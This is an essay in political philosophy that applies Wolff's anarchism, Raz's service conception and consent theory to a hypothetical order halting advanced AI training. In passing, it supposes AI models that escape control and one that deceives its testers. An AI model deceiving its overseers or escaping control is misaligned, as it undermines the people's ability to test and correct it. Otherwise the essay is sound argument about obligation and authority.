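# Consent and autonomy objections to a halt on AI development justified by its results

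## What a halt order claims, and the theory of authority behind it

Political authority is a right to rule, meaning the power to give other people duties by telling them what to do. Governments claim it whenever they legislate, and philosophers have long disagreed about what, if anything, could give it to them. One well-known answer appeals to results, holding that people ought to obey a government when they act better with its directives than without them. Since 2022 researchers and campaigners have proposed halts on the development of advanced AI, and the usual defence of a halt is the same kind of argument, with survival as the result. Philosophical anarchists and consent theorists, who belong to older traditions, both deny that a good result, however large, is enough to give anyone a duty to obey.

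In an imagined case, one actor can shut down any large computing cluster in the world, and it orders all developers to stop training AI models above a stated size. Here, "halt order" means this order, and "halting actor" means whoever issues and enforces it, which might be a state, a coalition or a company. A laboratory director is about to start a training run above the limit when she receives the order. She has studied the risks and believes that her run is safe. No treaty, contract or vote connects her to the halting actor. The dispute is over whether she should stop.

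### Three claims that travel together

Defenders of a halt will answer yes, and their reasons usually mix three claims that need different arguments.

One claim behind a halt order is that the halting actor may cut the power to the director's cluster, or seize it, if preventing a catastrophe takes that much force. This permission to stop does not settle what the director owes. Similarly, a passer-by may knock a lit match out of a stranger's hand at a petrol station without holding any official position or demanding the stranger's obedience.

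Another claim is that the director ought to stop because her work endangers other people. If she has that duty, she owes it to the people she puts at risk, and she would have it even if there were no halting actor.

The remaining claim is that she ought to stop because the halting actor told her to. This is a duty to obey, and it is the only one of these claims that involves authority. The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970) drew the same distinction in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, where he defined obeying as doing what someone tells you to do "because he tells you to do it." Wolff insisted on the point because subjects often have other good reasons to comply, even under the most unjust government. The government may command what they had to do anyway, or defiance may cause more harm than submission. A subject can be right to comply for such reasons even if the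 government has no right to command.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) also separates the question of whether a state may use force from whether people have a duty to obey it, though not everyone thinks the answers are independent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin allowed that a state may sometimes coerce people who have no duty to obey it, but he denied that a general policy of coercion could be right unless the law were, in general, a source of real obligations. A halt order is a general policy, so if Dworkin is right, a halting actor that stops claiming people have a duty to obey will have trouble defending its use of force as well. John Locke leaned toward treating the answers as independent, since he thought that everyone, at least outside political society, has a power to enforce the law of nature.

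Some theorists reduce authority to little more than a permission to settle questions for a society and enforce the settlement, with no corresponding duty to obey. On this view, the director has no duty to comply, so she does nothing wrong by hiding her cluster from the inspectors. The halting actor can say that she has made its work harder, and it can keep looking for the cluster, but it cannot say that she has wronged anyone. Most governments want to say more than that to people who evade their laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority distinguishes a stronger status, a claim-right to rule, which corresponds to a duty on the part of subjects. A halting actor with that right could say that a director who disobeys wrongs the halting actor itself.

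### The safe run as a test

When a run is dangerous, all three claims favor stopping it, and nobody can tell which of them the case for stopping depends on. So suppose that the director's run would in fact do no harm, but the halt order forbids it anyway. Call this the safe run. Her duty not to endanger others doesn't apply, because there is no danger. The permission to stop may still cover the run, if the halting actor cannot tell safe runs from dangerous ones and has to block them all. But a permission for the halting actor to use force gives her no reason to stop voluntarily, so of the three claims, only the order could give her one.

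The test case has to exclude reasons to stop that come from consequences. Otherwise, the director might stop because she fears punishment, because a rival might see her training a model and start an unsafe run, or because news of her breach might weaken the halt everywhere. So in the test case, nobody finds out, nobody follows her, and the finished model harms no one.

The director's own confidence that the run is safe is harder to set aside. If she trains on a hunch, she gambles with other people's lives even if the hunch turns out right, just as a driver does who races through a village and hits nobody. But in the purest version of the safe run, her belief is true and she has excellent grounds for it. Whether any developer could have such grounds is a factual question, and much depends on the answer.

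MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 10: Raz, "Authority and Justification"*, notes for a 2012 philosophy of law course, gives a more everyday version of the case. A driver comes to a stop sign in the desert. She would hurt nobody by driving on, and no one would find out. If she ought to stop, it can only be because the law requires it. Many people feel no pull to stop there, and some feel a slight one. With a halt order, a mistake could do more harm, and AI developers may be less able than the driver to tell whether going ahead is safe.

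### Authority, power and advice

The notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 7: Wolff, "The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy"* distinguish three uses of the word "authority": expertise, as when a doctor is an authority on radiation therapy; permission, as when an assistant has the authority to read the boss's mail; and the right to rule. The director may well be an authority on her own models in the first sense, but her expertise doesn't give anyone a duty to obey her. The same is true of the halting actor's scientists, however good they are.

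A right to rule also differs from power, the ability to make people comply. In Wolff's example, he hands his wallet to a thief with a gun because the alternative is worse, but he doesn't think the thief has a right to the money. He pays his taxes even when he thinks he could get away with not paying, and if he does dodge them, he thinks of himself as cheating the government, whereas nobody would describe keeping money from a thief as cheating. Anyone who can switch off every large cluster on earth has plenty of power, but the director wants to know whether the halting actor also has a right to rule.

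Wolff distinguishes a descriptive sense of authority, in which people acknowledge someone's right to rule, from a normative sense, in which the person really has that right. Political scientists can study whether people acknowledge a right, but everyone who does so could be mistaken. Wolff thought it possible that no state in history has had a right to its subjects' obedience. So if nearly every developer came to regard the halting actor as entitled to command, it would have authority in the descriptive sense, but the director would still not know whether it had a right to command her.

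A halt order also differs from advice. Hobbes's *Leviathan* defines a command as telling someone to do a thing "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it," and counsel as telling someone to do it and giving reasons. Suppose the halting actor publishes evidence that models above the limit tend to escape control, and the director stops because the evidence convinces her. She has taken counsel. In Wolff's terms, she has acknowledged the force of an argument, and the halting actor was merely the occasion on which she came to see her duty, as a friend or her own conscience could have been. Now suppose the evidence turns out not to apply to her training run. She may resume if she was following advice, but not if the halting actor had authority over her, because the order still stands.

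Philosophers call a reason of this sort content-independent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as having force that does not depend on the nature or merits of the action required. For example, someone who has promised to be at the station at noon ought to be there at noon, and would have had just as much reason to be there at one if they had promised that instead. A content-independent duty can still be limited in scope. The halting actor might have authority over the size of training runs but not over what anyone publishes. The duty can also be minor, and stronger reasons may defeat it. The Encyclopedia's example is the obligation not to walk on a stranger's lawn without consent, which is a real obligation even though very little is at stake.

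The halting actor needs a content-independent duty, one that covers safe and dangerous runs alike, for a practical reason. If the order bound only developers whose runs really were dangerous, each director would have to decide for herself whether her run was dangerous, as she did before the order.

### The service conception

Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a legal philosopher who taught at Oxford and Columbia, tried to explain how such a duty could exist. He set out his theory in the 1980s and returned to it in *The Problem of Authority* (Raz 2006). Under this theory, which he called the service conception, authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. The philosopher David Owens explains in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that you may be likelier to do what you ought to do anyway if you let someone else decide for you than if you decide for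 yourself. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls Raz's theory the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. Raz's ruler is there to serve the people who obey, whereas Hobbes had inferred that whoever commands seeks his own benefit.

A ruler serves the reasons of the people they govern, which may differ from those people's wishes. Kirby explains that, on Raz's view, having a reason to act is a matter of fact, so someone can have a reason whether or not she believes she does. The director has a reason not to kill people even when she would rather not think about it.

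The theory has three main parts. One is the dependence thesis, which holds that an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An actor ordering a halt should therefore ask what the developers themselves have reason to do, given the danger. A company that halted its competitors to keep its lead would be deciding on the wrong grounds. Kirby treats the thesis as a condition of legitimacy, and on that reading the company would lack authority even if its order happened to save lives.

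The theory relies mainly on the normal justification thesis, which compares two ways the director could act. She can try to act on her own reasons directly, judging each run as it comes, or she can accept the halting actor's directives as binding and try to follow them. The normal way to show that the halting actor has authority over her is to show that she would conform better to her reasons by following the directives. Because the comparison is about her conduct, the halting actor need not be wiser than she is in general. The comparison has to be made separately for each person and each subject. The MIT notes on Raz describe the resulting duty as "checkerboard", meaning that it may apply to some laws and people but not others.

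Raz's independence condition limits the thesis to matters where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker with a fine record might choose better spouses than people choose for themselves, but that would not give anyone a duty to marry as the matchmaker directs. In some matters it is important that people decide for themselves, even if they decide worse. Kirby traces the condition to the value Raz placed on people partly shaping their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose.

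Raz's example of rules on medicines shows how the parts of his theory fit together. A patient already has reason not to poison herself. She cannot run clinical trials, and she will avoid harm more reliably by following the official rules on which drugs are safe than by trusting her own reading of the literature, so she meets the normal justification thesis. Few people think choosing their own drugs matters more than choosing safe ones, so she also meets the independence condition. If the regulator based its rules on the evidence about safety, it respected the dependence thesis. She ought to follow the rules, and on Raz's account they replace her own weighing of the matters they settle rather than adding one more consideration to it. Raz called this pre-emption. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he allowed that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on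 the safety of drugs, since she may do no better by deferring, and the director of the laboratory is likely to think she is in the same position.

### Why extinction looks like the best case

If any purpose could give someone authority on these terms, preventing human extinction ought to. The dependence thesis is easy to satisfy because every developer shares the halting actor's reason. Although people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, hardly anyone disputes that there is a strong reason not to cause one.

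The size of the harm also means that an order can satisfy the normal justification thesis even if it is wrong about most runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over her career the director will consider a hundred runs above the limit. Ninety-nine are harmless and one would kill everyone, and her safety tests catch the lethal run nine times in ten. If she decides for herself, she trains all the harmless models and runs a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone. If she obeys, she loses ninety-nine useful models and kills nobody. Write *v* for the value of a harmless model and *L* for the loss in a catastrophe. Her expected loss is 0.1 × *L* if she decides and 99 × *v* if she obeys, so obeying is better whenever *L* is more than 990 times *v*. Extinction easily meets that condition. The order is wrong about ninety-nine of her hundred runs, including the safe run, but she still conforms better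 to her own reasons by following it.

The arithmetic assumes that the director cannot tell in advance which runs her tests have judged correctly. If she could check some class of runs beyond doubt, she would do better still by making an exception for those runs and obeying everywhere else. She would then be like the driver in the desert. On the MIT notes' reading of Raz's theory, that driver has no reason to stop, because the law so clearly fails to reflect the reasons that apply to the driver. How much authority the halting actor has over a careful director therefore depends on how good the science of testing AI models is.

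Other features of the case help the halting actor even if the director is a good judge. The MIT notes list ways a directive can make a difference even to people who know their reasons perfectly well, and two apply here. First, reasons sometimes leave the exact answer open, as they do with speed limits. The danger doesn't determine one model size at which to stop, but developers who want to stop together need a single limit. Second, people sometimes face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Laboratories in a race may be in that position, with each preferring that everyone stop but training if it expects the rest to train. An order backed by enough power can change what they expect of one another.

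The independence condition is met when getting the answer right matters more than reaching it alone. It is hard to think of a matter that meets this condition more clearly than whether to halt AI development, because people have to be alive to run their own lives.

Even if Raz's theory establishes a duty to obey, that duty would not by itself permit the halting actor to force a stop. The MIT notes object to Raz that a state may not generally force people to do what they have most reason to do, and that it is unclear why this should change when the law helps them do it. Consent also has little place in the theory. Kirby reports that, for Raz, consent can be enough to justify a regime that falls just short of the other conditions, but cannot in general justify an authority that fails them. So on Raz's terms, the director's lack of any tie to the halting actor hardly counts against the order.

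Wolff objects that a responsible person must make the final decision about her own acts, and that she gives up this moral autonomy if she stops because someone told her to. On his view, the director may have excellent reasons to do what the order requires, but she can have no duty to obey it.

Consent theorists, such as the philosopher A. John Simmons, hold that one person gains authority over another only if the other freely agrees to it. The director has not agreed, so on their view the halting actor would have no right to her obedience even if the halt saved her life and everyone else's.

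## 1970: Wolff's argument that a responsible person cannot obey

Wolff came to the problem of authority through the campaign against nuclear weapons. In the preface to the 1998 edition of *In Defense of Anarchism*, he recalled that in 1960, as a young instructor at Harvard, he got into an argument about the arms race that turned into a shouting match and ended with him running down Massachusetts Avenue in a panic. He retreated into political theory to keep his sanity. His 2022 blog post *Anarchism, Sort Of* dates the quarrel to 1963 and names his opponent as Zbigniew Brzezinski, later President Carter's national security adviser. Wolff had wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but he thought the people in authority were bringing it on, and he began to ask what gave them a right to command.

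Wolff at first expected to find an answer that favored democracy. He told a class at Columbia that he would solve the problem, but halfway through the semester he had to admit that he had failed. After more failures, he decided that no justification existed. He published the result as a short book, *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), whose first chapter is "The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy."

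### From responsibility to anarchism

The argument has six steps:

1. Anyone who can choose how to act, and can reason about the choice, has a duty to take responsibility for what they do.
2. Taking responsibility means trying to find out what one ought to do and making the final decision oneself. This is moral autonomy.
3. A person has authority over others only if they have a duty to do as that person says because that person says it.
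4. Anyone who accepts such a duty lets somebody else make the final decision.
5. So nobody can take full responsibility for their acts and also accept another person's authority.
6. The duty to take responsibility is a continuing one, so no state has a right to its subjects' obedience.

Wolff took the first step of his argument from Kant and did not defend it. He admits in his preface that he had "simply taken for granted an entire ethical theory."

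The second step requires a responsible person to gather knowledge, examine her motives, predict outcomes and criticize her principles, and she may still act wrongly. Wolff says that she may learn about her duties from others as a mathematician does, by following a proof she would not have thought of herself, but not as people learn from an explorer, by believing reports of things they cannot see. So the laboratory director can read the halting actor's evidence and change her mind, provided that she checks the reasoning.

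By Wolff's standard, a director who starts a large training run because her investors want it neglects her duty as badly as one who stops because she was ordered to. His conclusion covers any claim by one person to authority over another, so her engineers have no duty to obey her either, unless they have promised to. He adds that people always remain responsible for what they do, even if they give up their autonomy, so engineers who train a lethal model on instructions are still answerable for it.

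The gap in the argument is between steps 5 and 6. The first five steps show at most that accepting authority conflicts with one duty. Duties often conflict, and a duty can be real even when another outweighs it. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help an injured stranger still had a duty to keep the promise. To reach step 6, Wolff needs the duty of autonomy to outweigh every duty that conflicts with it.

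### The captain of the sinking ship

People who deny any duty to obey can still do what they are told. Wolff imagines himself on a sinking ship where the captain is giving orders for manning the lifeboats and everyone else obeys him because he is the captain. Wolff may decide to do what the captain says because disobedience would cause harmful confusion. He can do so without granting that the captain has authority, since he would make the same decision, for the same reasons, if an ordinary passenger had started issuing "orders" and the others had begun to follow them.

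A director who agreed with Wolff could treat the halt order the same way. She might think widespread defiance would be disastrous, and so shut down her cluster, urge other laboratories to do the same and help the inspectors. She would still deny that she owed the halting actor obedience, and she would go along just as readily with a self-appointed committee of scientists if the other laboratories were following it.

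The director's own government would have no special claim on her either. When Wolff is on holiday in Britain, he obeys British law out of prudence and because public order does good. He says an anarchist has only reasons of that kind for obeying the law at home. On his argument, the director has no duty to obey any government, so it would make no difference to her duty that the actor imposing the halt is foreign.

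Emmanuel Ani, a philosopher at the University of Ghana, thinks this makes the conflict look worse than it is. In *Responding to Robert Wolff's In Defense of Anarchism* (2014), he argues that authority and autonomy are compatible when people have their own moral or practical convictions for obeying. The passenger on the ship has such convictions, and Wolff agrees that he acts autonomously. In cases like that, Ani and Wolff disagree mainly about whether to call the passenger's conduct obedience.

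In the safe run, though, the disagreement affects what the director may do. The passenger went along because defiance would cause confusion. The director's run would cause none, because nobody finds out, nobody copies her and the model harms no one. She has no conviction of her own that favors stopping, and on Wolff's argument the order by itself gives her no reason to stop, so she may train the model. Course notes from Pomona College apply his view to stop signs: people should stop because driving on is dangerous, and the state's command adds no further reason.

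Few real runs are as clear-cut as that, so a director who followed Wolff might comply with a halt for years. But the halting actor could not rely on her, because she would reconsider whenever her own estimate of the danger changed.

The ship case also depends on the other passengers. They obey the captain *because he is the captain*, which is why defiance is so disruptive. Wolff concedes something similar about society when he calls its few autonomous members "parasitic" on the obedient masses. A ship full of people like him could still follow the captain if each expected the others to, but that expectation could not rest on a belief in the captain's right to command. If developers all thought like Wolff, an actor trying to halt AI development would need another way to make them expect one another's compliance, such as using force or persuading them that the danger was real.

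### One negative vote

Wolff thinks one arrangement, which he calls unanimous direct democracy, reconciles authority with autonomy. Every member votes on every law, and a law passes only if everyone votes for it, so the members are subject only to laws they have willed themselves.

Wolff's example is a community that unanimously adopts principles for compulsory arbitration. A member who voted for the principles later loses a case under them. Wolff says that the member has a duty to accept the ruling, and that the arbitration board has authority over him although he keeps his autonomy. By the same reasoning, if every developer in the world voted for a limit on model size and a board to apply it, and the board later forbade the director's run, she would have a duty to stop even though the run was safe.

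But a single negative vote defeats any motion. If one laboratory votes against the halt, the halt binds no one, and every developer again decides for itself. Even a unanimous vote would not bind companies founded afterwards, since Wolff repeated in 1998 that people can remain autonomous only under laws for which they have voted.

Wolff thought unanimity could last among self-interested people if each was convinced that cooperation was in their interest and would collapse without full agreement. Laboratories that all wanted to escape a race might be in that position. However, the halt would fail if even one of them thought the danger was exaggerated or held out for better terms.

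Wolff argues that neither majority rule nor representation obliges a lone dissenter to obey. Under majority rule, the outvoted member has considered a proposal and rejected it, and a stronger power then forces it on him. On his view, a treaty to halt AI development that a legislature ratified would not bind the director either, because her representative voted without instructions from her. Wolff imagines an election with four issues, on which the voters have three, four, two and three options. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible platforms, so voters could be sure of finding a candidate who agreed with them on all four issues only if 72 people stood.

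Wolff accepts that a promise to obey creates an obligation. If citizens promise to accept whatever the majority decides, he argues, the state they found is legitimate, but they have entered "voluntary slavery." He therefore agrees with consent theorists that the director could give the halting actor authority over her by freely agreeing to obey, but he adds that she would forfeit her autonomy by doing so.

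Critics replied that Wolff's reasoning would also make it wrong to promise to meet a friend in the afternoon. Ward, in *Never Trust a Wolff?*, defends Wolff by pointing out that everyday promises have limits, whereas a promise to obey the law is open-ended. If Ward is right, the director could remain autonomous after promising to stay below a stated model size for two years, but not after promising to do whatever the halting actor might order later.

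Defenders of majority rule argue that it keeps the peace and promotes the general welfare. Wolff accepts that such benefits may justify a person's own decision to cooperate, but he calls them "strictly irrelevant" as proofs of a right to command. Survival is a far greater benefit than any he discusses there, but his objection still applies because he rejects benefits of any size as proof of that right.

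Wolff's discussion of Rousseau covers an argument that a halting actor might well find attractive. A hospital intern mistakes appendicitis for poisoning and orders a stomach pump, which would kill the patient. A senior doctor overrules him, and the intern still gets what he most wanted, a living patient. Rousseau thought outvoted citizens were in a similar position, because the majority had shown them what would really serve the common good they were aiming at. The halting actor could likewise tell a director with a lethal run that stopping it gave her what she wanted. Wolff answers that Rousseau needs the majority to be right every time, and that there is no reason to assume it will be. In the safe run, the halting actor is wrong about the danger, so stopping the director overrides her decision without giving her what she was aiming at.

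Wolff's position is harder to accept when he applies it to national defense, which he would leave to volunteers. If too few came forward, he says, it would be illegitimate to command anyone to fight, and he asks why a nation should continue to exist if its people do not wish to defend it. Even if a people may let its own state lapse, a laboratory that refuses to join a halt may also be risking the lives of people who wanted one. Wolff says little in his book about whether a catastrophe on that scale could override the duty of autonomy.

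### Frankfurt and Reiman

Wolff concludes that the just state, like the round square and the married bachelor, cannot exist. Yet he accepts unanimous democracy as legitimate, and he also says that any state founded on its citizens' promise to obey is legitimate. Ward lists the philosopher Harry Frankfurt among several critics who found Wolff inconsistent in calling the just state logically impossible. The charge seems right. Wolff is entitled to a weaker conclusion, that authority can coexist with autonomy only under conditions that hardly any large group will meet. That is still enough to deny authority to a halting actor whose order some developers reject.

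Frankfurt (1973) and others also said that Wolff was not a real anarchist, and Wolff later more or less agreed. In 2022 he called the book's title "bait and switch" and said he had no idea how an anarchist society would work, but he was still "absolutely certain" that there could be no legitimate state.

Jeffrey Reiman's *In Defense of Political Philosophy* (1972) was the most sustained reply. As Ani explains, Reiman agreed with Wolff that nobody has the moral authority to make an act obligatory just by ordering it, any more than an artist can make a painting beautiful by calling it beautiful. He called the alternative a "wild-card morality," in which people have a moral duty whose content somebody else fills in later. But he thought that Wolff had confused moral authority with political authority. A state's commands are legally binding, and they can be legally binding on someone who has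 a moral duty to break them. Reiman would judge a state's legitimacy by comparing the moral consequences of its coercion with those of other systems, or of having no state.

On Reiman's account, a halting actor that saved everyone's lives would be legitimate. The safe run would be illegal, but the director would have no moral duty to give it up just because the halting actor said so. Reiman therefore defends something close to a permission for the halting actor to stop the run.

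Wolff also argues that coercion doesn't take away moral autonomy, which he defines as making the final decision about what one *should* do. A director whose cluster has lost power can still decide whether she ought to be training a model. So even if Wolff is right that she has no duty to obey the halting actor, it doesn't follow that cutting the power is wrong.

Ani complains that Reiman makes the state look like an instrument of coercion, which is what worried people like Wolff. He also complains that Reiman separates politics from ethics but then judges political systems by their moral effects. This second complaint is less persuasive, because a political system can have good moral effects without creating a moral duty to obey it.

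Wolff's reply to Reiman appeared in a 1976 printing of *In Defense of Anarchism*. The original text already offers one defense, because it defines authority as a right to command that comes with a duty to obey, and Reiman agrees that states cannot create such a duty by fiat. In the 1998 preface, Wolff also rejected any test of legitimacy based on results. He wrote that a state's commands could become legitimate only if the people who were supposed to obey them had issued them collectively, and that neither the wisdom of the commands nor the expertise of their drafters could make them legitimate.

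William Edmundson (1998), whose reply Ani also discusses, argued that a state can be legitimate even if people have no general duty to obey the law, because they still have a smaller duty not to interfere when a just state enforces it. Under that rule the director could start her safe run, but she could not resist the inspectors when they arrived. Ani sides with Dagger, who objected that people stop for a police officer because she is an officer *of the law*, so the smaller duty depends on the larger one. This objection seems hasty for an emergency, when someone might have good reason not to obstruct people who are trying to prevent a disaster, whoever they work for.

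### The doctor, and how strict the duty is

One of Wolff's own examples weakens his argument more than Reiman's distinction does. Wolff says that when he entrusts himself to a doctor, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes. He counts this as giving up his autonomy over his health and calls it obviously reasonable. He even wonders whether keeping that autonomy is ever reasonable in a world of technical expertise.

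If so, the duty of autonomy does not always override other considerations, and step 6 fails as it stands. Wolff could reply that the patient is reasonable but still neglecting a duty, though a duty that sensible people set aside whenever they fall ill would be a strange one. But the example doesn't show that anyone has authority. A patient who stops taking her pills may be foolish, but she has not wronged the doctor, because the doctor never had a right to her obedience.

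Wolff says that people must achieve autonomy "wherever and whenever possible," which can be read in two ways. If deciding badly counts as deciding for oneself, autonomy is nearly always possible, so the duty is close to absolute and the patient violates it. More plausibly, Wolff means wherever a person can reach an informed decision. But then people who lack the knowledge to judge a matter have no such duty, and his argument no longer protects them.

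Wolff's example is nuclear policy. He argued that American citizens had an obligation to master enough science to follow the debates and reach an independent conclusion. He thought this less difficult than it sounds, because policy rarely depends on technical details, but some of the science was essential. People who do not understand radiation cannot have an opinion on bomb shelters, and the choice between first-strike and second-strike strategies depended on whether shelters would work. By the same standard, a citizen who wants a say on a halt needs to learn some of the science behind it. The director already has, and if anyone has a duty to decide for herself, she does. But if the science of testing models is too weak for even a specialist to tell a safe run from a lethal one, she may be no better placed to decide than the patient.

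Beauchamp and Witkowski (1973), in *A Critique of Pure Anarchism*, take Wolff to hold both that people have a primary obligation to refuse to be ruled and that they are "normally" obliged to remain autonomous. "Normally" is the critics' word, but it suits what Wolff says about the doctor. An obligation that only normally holds has exceptions, and preventing extinction would be an obvious candidate for one. In 1998 Wolff described two positions on political systems that fall short of unanimity. An absolutist regards anything less than full autonomy as enslavement, while a relativist thinks that autonomy comes in degrees and that more is better. For a relativist, the director loses a little autonomy by obeying an order that covers only the size of training runs, and she can weigh that loss against the lives at risk.

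Wolff's passage on choosing by lot suggests a still milder duty. Someone lost in a forest, with no idea which way is best, may as well close his eyes, spin around and walk in whatever direction he ends up facing. Wolff says this is no loss of autonomy, because the duty requires only that people use all the information available to them. So a director who could not tell safe runs from lethal ones could adopt a fixed limit as her own policy and remain autonomous. She might even choose the halting actor's limit, if she had no better one.

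But the information available to her includes evidence about who judges these matters well. Suppose this evidence shows that the halting actor makes fewer fatal mistakes than she does, so she decides to follow its directives on training runs, even when she would have decided differently. Wolff would say that she has forfeited her autonomy. Yet she used all the information she had and made the decision herself, and Raz would soon argue that such a decision can be rational.

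## 1975 to 1986: Raz's first reply, that obeying can be reasonable

Raz began his reply in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), a book about how rules and commands affect what people have reason to do. In one of its examples, Ann has had a long and upsetting day. Late in the evening a friend offers her a complicated investment, which she must accept or refuse by midnight. All the information she needs is in the papers on her table. She turns it down because she is too tired to trust any conclusion she might reach, though for all she knows it is a very good investment.

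Ann's tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the fees, the returns and everything else in the papers. Raz called a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason, and he called ordinary reasons for or against an act first-order reasons. Exclusionary reasons aren't weighed against the reasons they exclude. If Ann's tiredness were a drawback of the investment, like a high fee, a high enough return would outweigh it, but she can't trust her own reading of the return either. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, reports that Raz later described the widespread use of exclusionary reasons as "the only novel thesis" of the book.

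Another character, Jeremy, is a soldier whose officer orders him to seize a tradesman's van. A friend gives him weighty reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits the friend may be right, but he thinks a subordinate should follow orders even if they are mistaken and disobeying would do no harm. The laboratory director with the safe run is in almost the same position. Jeremy would refuse to commit an atrocity, so he doesn't think an order excludes every reason against it. The example describes how people who accept authority think, but Raz still had to show that they are ever right to think that way.

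*Political obligation as a moral necessity* (Luo 2018) explains that Raz regarded obligations as "protected" reasons, which combine a reason to do something with an exclusionary reason to disregard considerations against it. If the halt order binds the director, it gives her a reason to stop and means she should not act on her own view that the run is safe.

### Acting on one's own judgment

Raz used this idea against Wolff in "Legitimate Authority", an essay in *The Authority of Law* (1979). He accepted that people should act on their own judgment of what they ought to do, all things considered, but denied that they must always act on their own weighing of the first-order reasons. If exclusionary reasons exist, "all things" includes them, so the two principles can require different acts. Ann follows only the first. She has considered everything, including her exhaustion, and concluded for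 herself that she shouldn't act on her view of the investment.

The director can reason the same way. Her tests have convinced her that the run is safe, and if she considered only the danger and the value of the model, she would train it. But she also wants her models to be safe, and she knows that a regulator working for the halting actor has caught mistakes she missed. She concludes that she should follow the regulator on questions of this kind. This is her own judgment, all things considered, so she remains autonomous if autonomy requires only acting on such judgments. On Raz's view, Wolff wrongly assumed that anyone who accepts a duty to obey lets somebody else make the final decision.

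This reply shows that authority is possible, and Raz claimed no more than that. If no exclusionary reason were ever valid, Wolff's argument would still succeed.

Several philosophers have doubted that exclusionary reasons exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, some object that people can't choose which of their reasons they act on, and others think that supposed exclusionary reasons are really ordinary reasons that outweigh the rest. A milder proposal is that an order creates a presumption against acting on contrary reasons, and that people may set this presumption aside when they have good enough evidence. The director could reasonably comply on any of these views. But if the regulator's ruling is just strong evidence for her to weigh, it works like advice, and Wolff never objected to taking advice. Raz needs exclusion, or something close to it, to show that it can be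 reasonable to *obey* the ruling and not just to do what it says.

Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, credits Raz with answering Wolff on Wolff's own terms, since Raz doesn't play down the moral importance of autonomy. However, Gur argues that even if Raz's theory is correct, it leaves the tension between authority and autonomy in place and strikes a balance in which one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. For instance, the director uses her autonomy to decide whom to rely on, but she no longer decides about each run on its merits.

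Gur thinks the tension has practical consequences and cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In Milgram's experiments, many ordinary people gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Milgram thought the most far-reaching effect of submitting to authority was that people stopped feeling responsible. A laboratory that has relied on a regulator for years might likewise stop asking whether its models are safe.

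The best answer for Raz is to accept Gur's description and deny that it helps Wolff. Wolff needs authority to be incompatible with taking responsibility, and a cost in autonomy is not an incompatibility. People often use their judgment in ways that limit its later use, as when someone hands a friend the car keys before a party. Raz also let people go on thinking about excluded reasons as long as they didn't act on them, so the director could keep testing her model and argue publicly for a higher limit. That is only a partial safeguard, since many of Milgram's subjects protested and then went on giving shocks. ­

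### The arbitrator

Raz still had to explain when an exclusionary reason is valid, and he did so in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He modeled authorities on arbitrators, starting from the idea that they exist to mediate between people "and the right reasons that apply to them" (quoted in Himma, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*).

Suppose two people can't settle a dispute over a repair bill, so they refer it to an arbitrator. As the dependence thesis requires, the arbitrator should decide based on things like what their contract says and who caused the damage. After the ruling, both people should do as the arbitrator says because the arbitrator said it. The loser can't refuse to pay on the ground that the contract really favored him, because they asked the arbitrator to settle that question. If they could still act on their original arguments, there would have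 been no point in having an arbitrator.

The ruling pre-empts the reasons behind it, and Raz pointed out that anyone who adds it to those reasons counts them twice. Suppose the regulator forbids a run because the model has shown signs of deceiving its testers. If the director counts the deception as one reason to stop and the ruling as another, she gives the deception double weight. She should count only one of them, but Raz needed a further argument to show which.

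Raz allowed the parties to ignore an arbitrator's ruling if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turned up. He did not allow them to ignore it merely because they thought the arbitrator had weighed the old evidence badly.

The arbitrator is a convenient example for Raz because the parties agreed to accept the decision, whereas the director never agreed to anything. Raz used the example to show how an authoritative decision affects other reasons, and he relied on the normal justification thesis to explain where authority comes from. But the loser's promise to accept the ruling may be part of why ignoring it seems wrong.

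### A hundred runs

Raz's further argument compares rates of mistakes. Suppose that developers propose 100 training runs, of which 10 are dangerous. The director recognizes seven of the dangerous runs, and the regulator recognizes those seven and two more. If the director stops only when she agrees with the order, three dangerous runs go ahead, compared with one if she defers to the regulator.

She might try a compromise, making up her own mind first and then giving the regulator's opinion some extra weight. Suppose this changes her mind about one of the two dangerous runs that the regulator caught and she missed. Two dangerous runs then go ahead, which is better than the three she would allow on her own but worse than the one she would allow by deferring to the regulator. Raz thought the same would hold in general. Her rate of mistakes falls to the regulator's where the extra weight brings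 her to agree, but stays at her old, higher rate where she still disagrees. So she does best if she replaces her judgment completely with the regulator's.

The case so far leaves out the harmless runs. Suppose the regulator also forbids 20 of the 90 harmless runs, and the director would have stopped only five of those 20 herself. If she follows her own judgment, she makes eight mistakes, allowing three dangerous runs and stopping five harmless ones. If she defers, she makes 21, allowing one dangerous run and stopping 20 harmless ones. By number of mistakes alone she should trust herself, but the size of the harm matters too. Deferring prevents two more dangerous runs and gives up 15 more harmless ones, so it is better if a dangerous run does more than seven and a half times as much harm as a harmless run does good. That is easily true of a run that could kill everyone, but it may not be true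 of a run whose model might help someone write spam.

The case also assumes that the regulator catches everything the director catches. If it sometimes approved a dangerous run that she would have stopped, complete deference would let that run go ahead. However, a halt order only forbids runs and never requires them, so she can obey every prohibition and still cancel any run that worries her, benefiting from both the regulator's judgment and her own.

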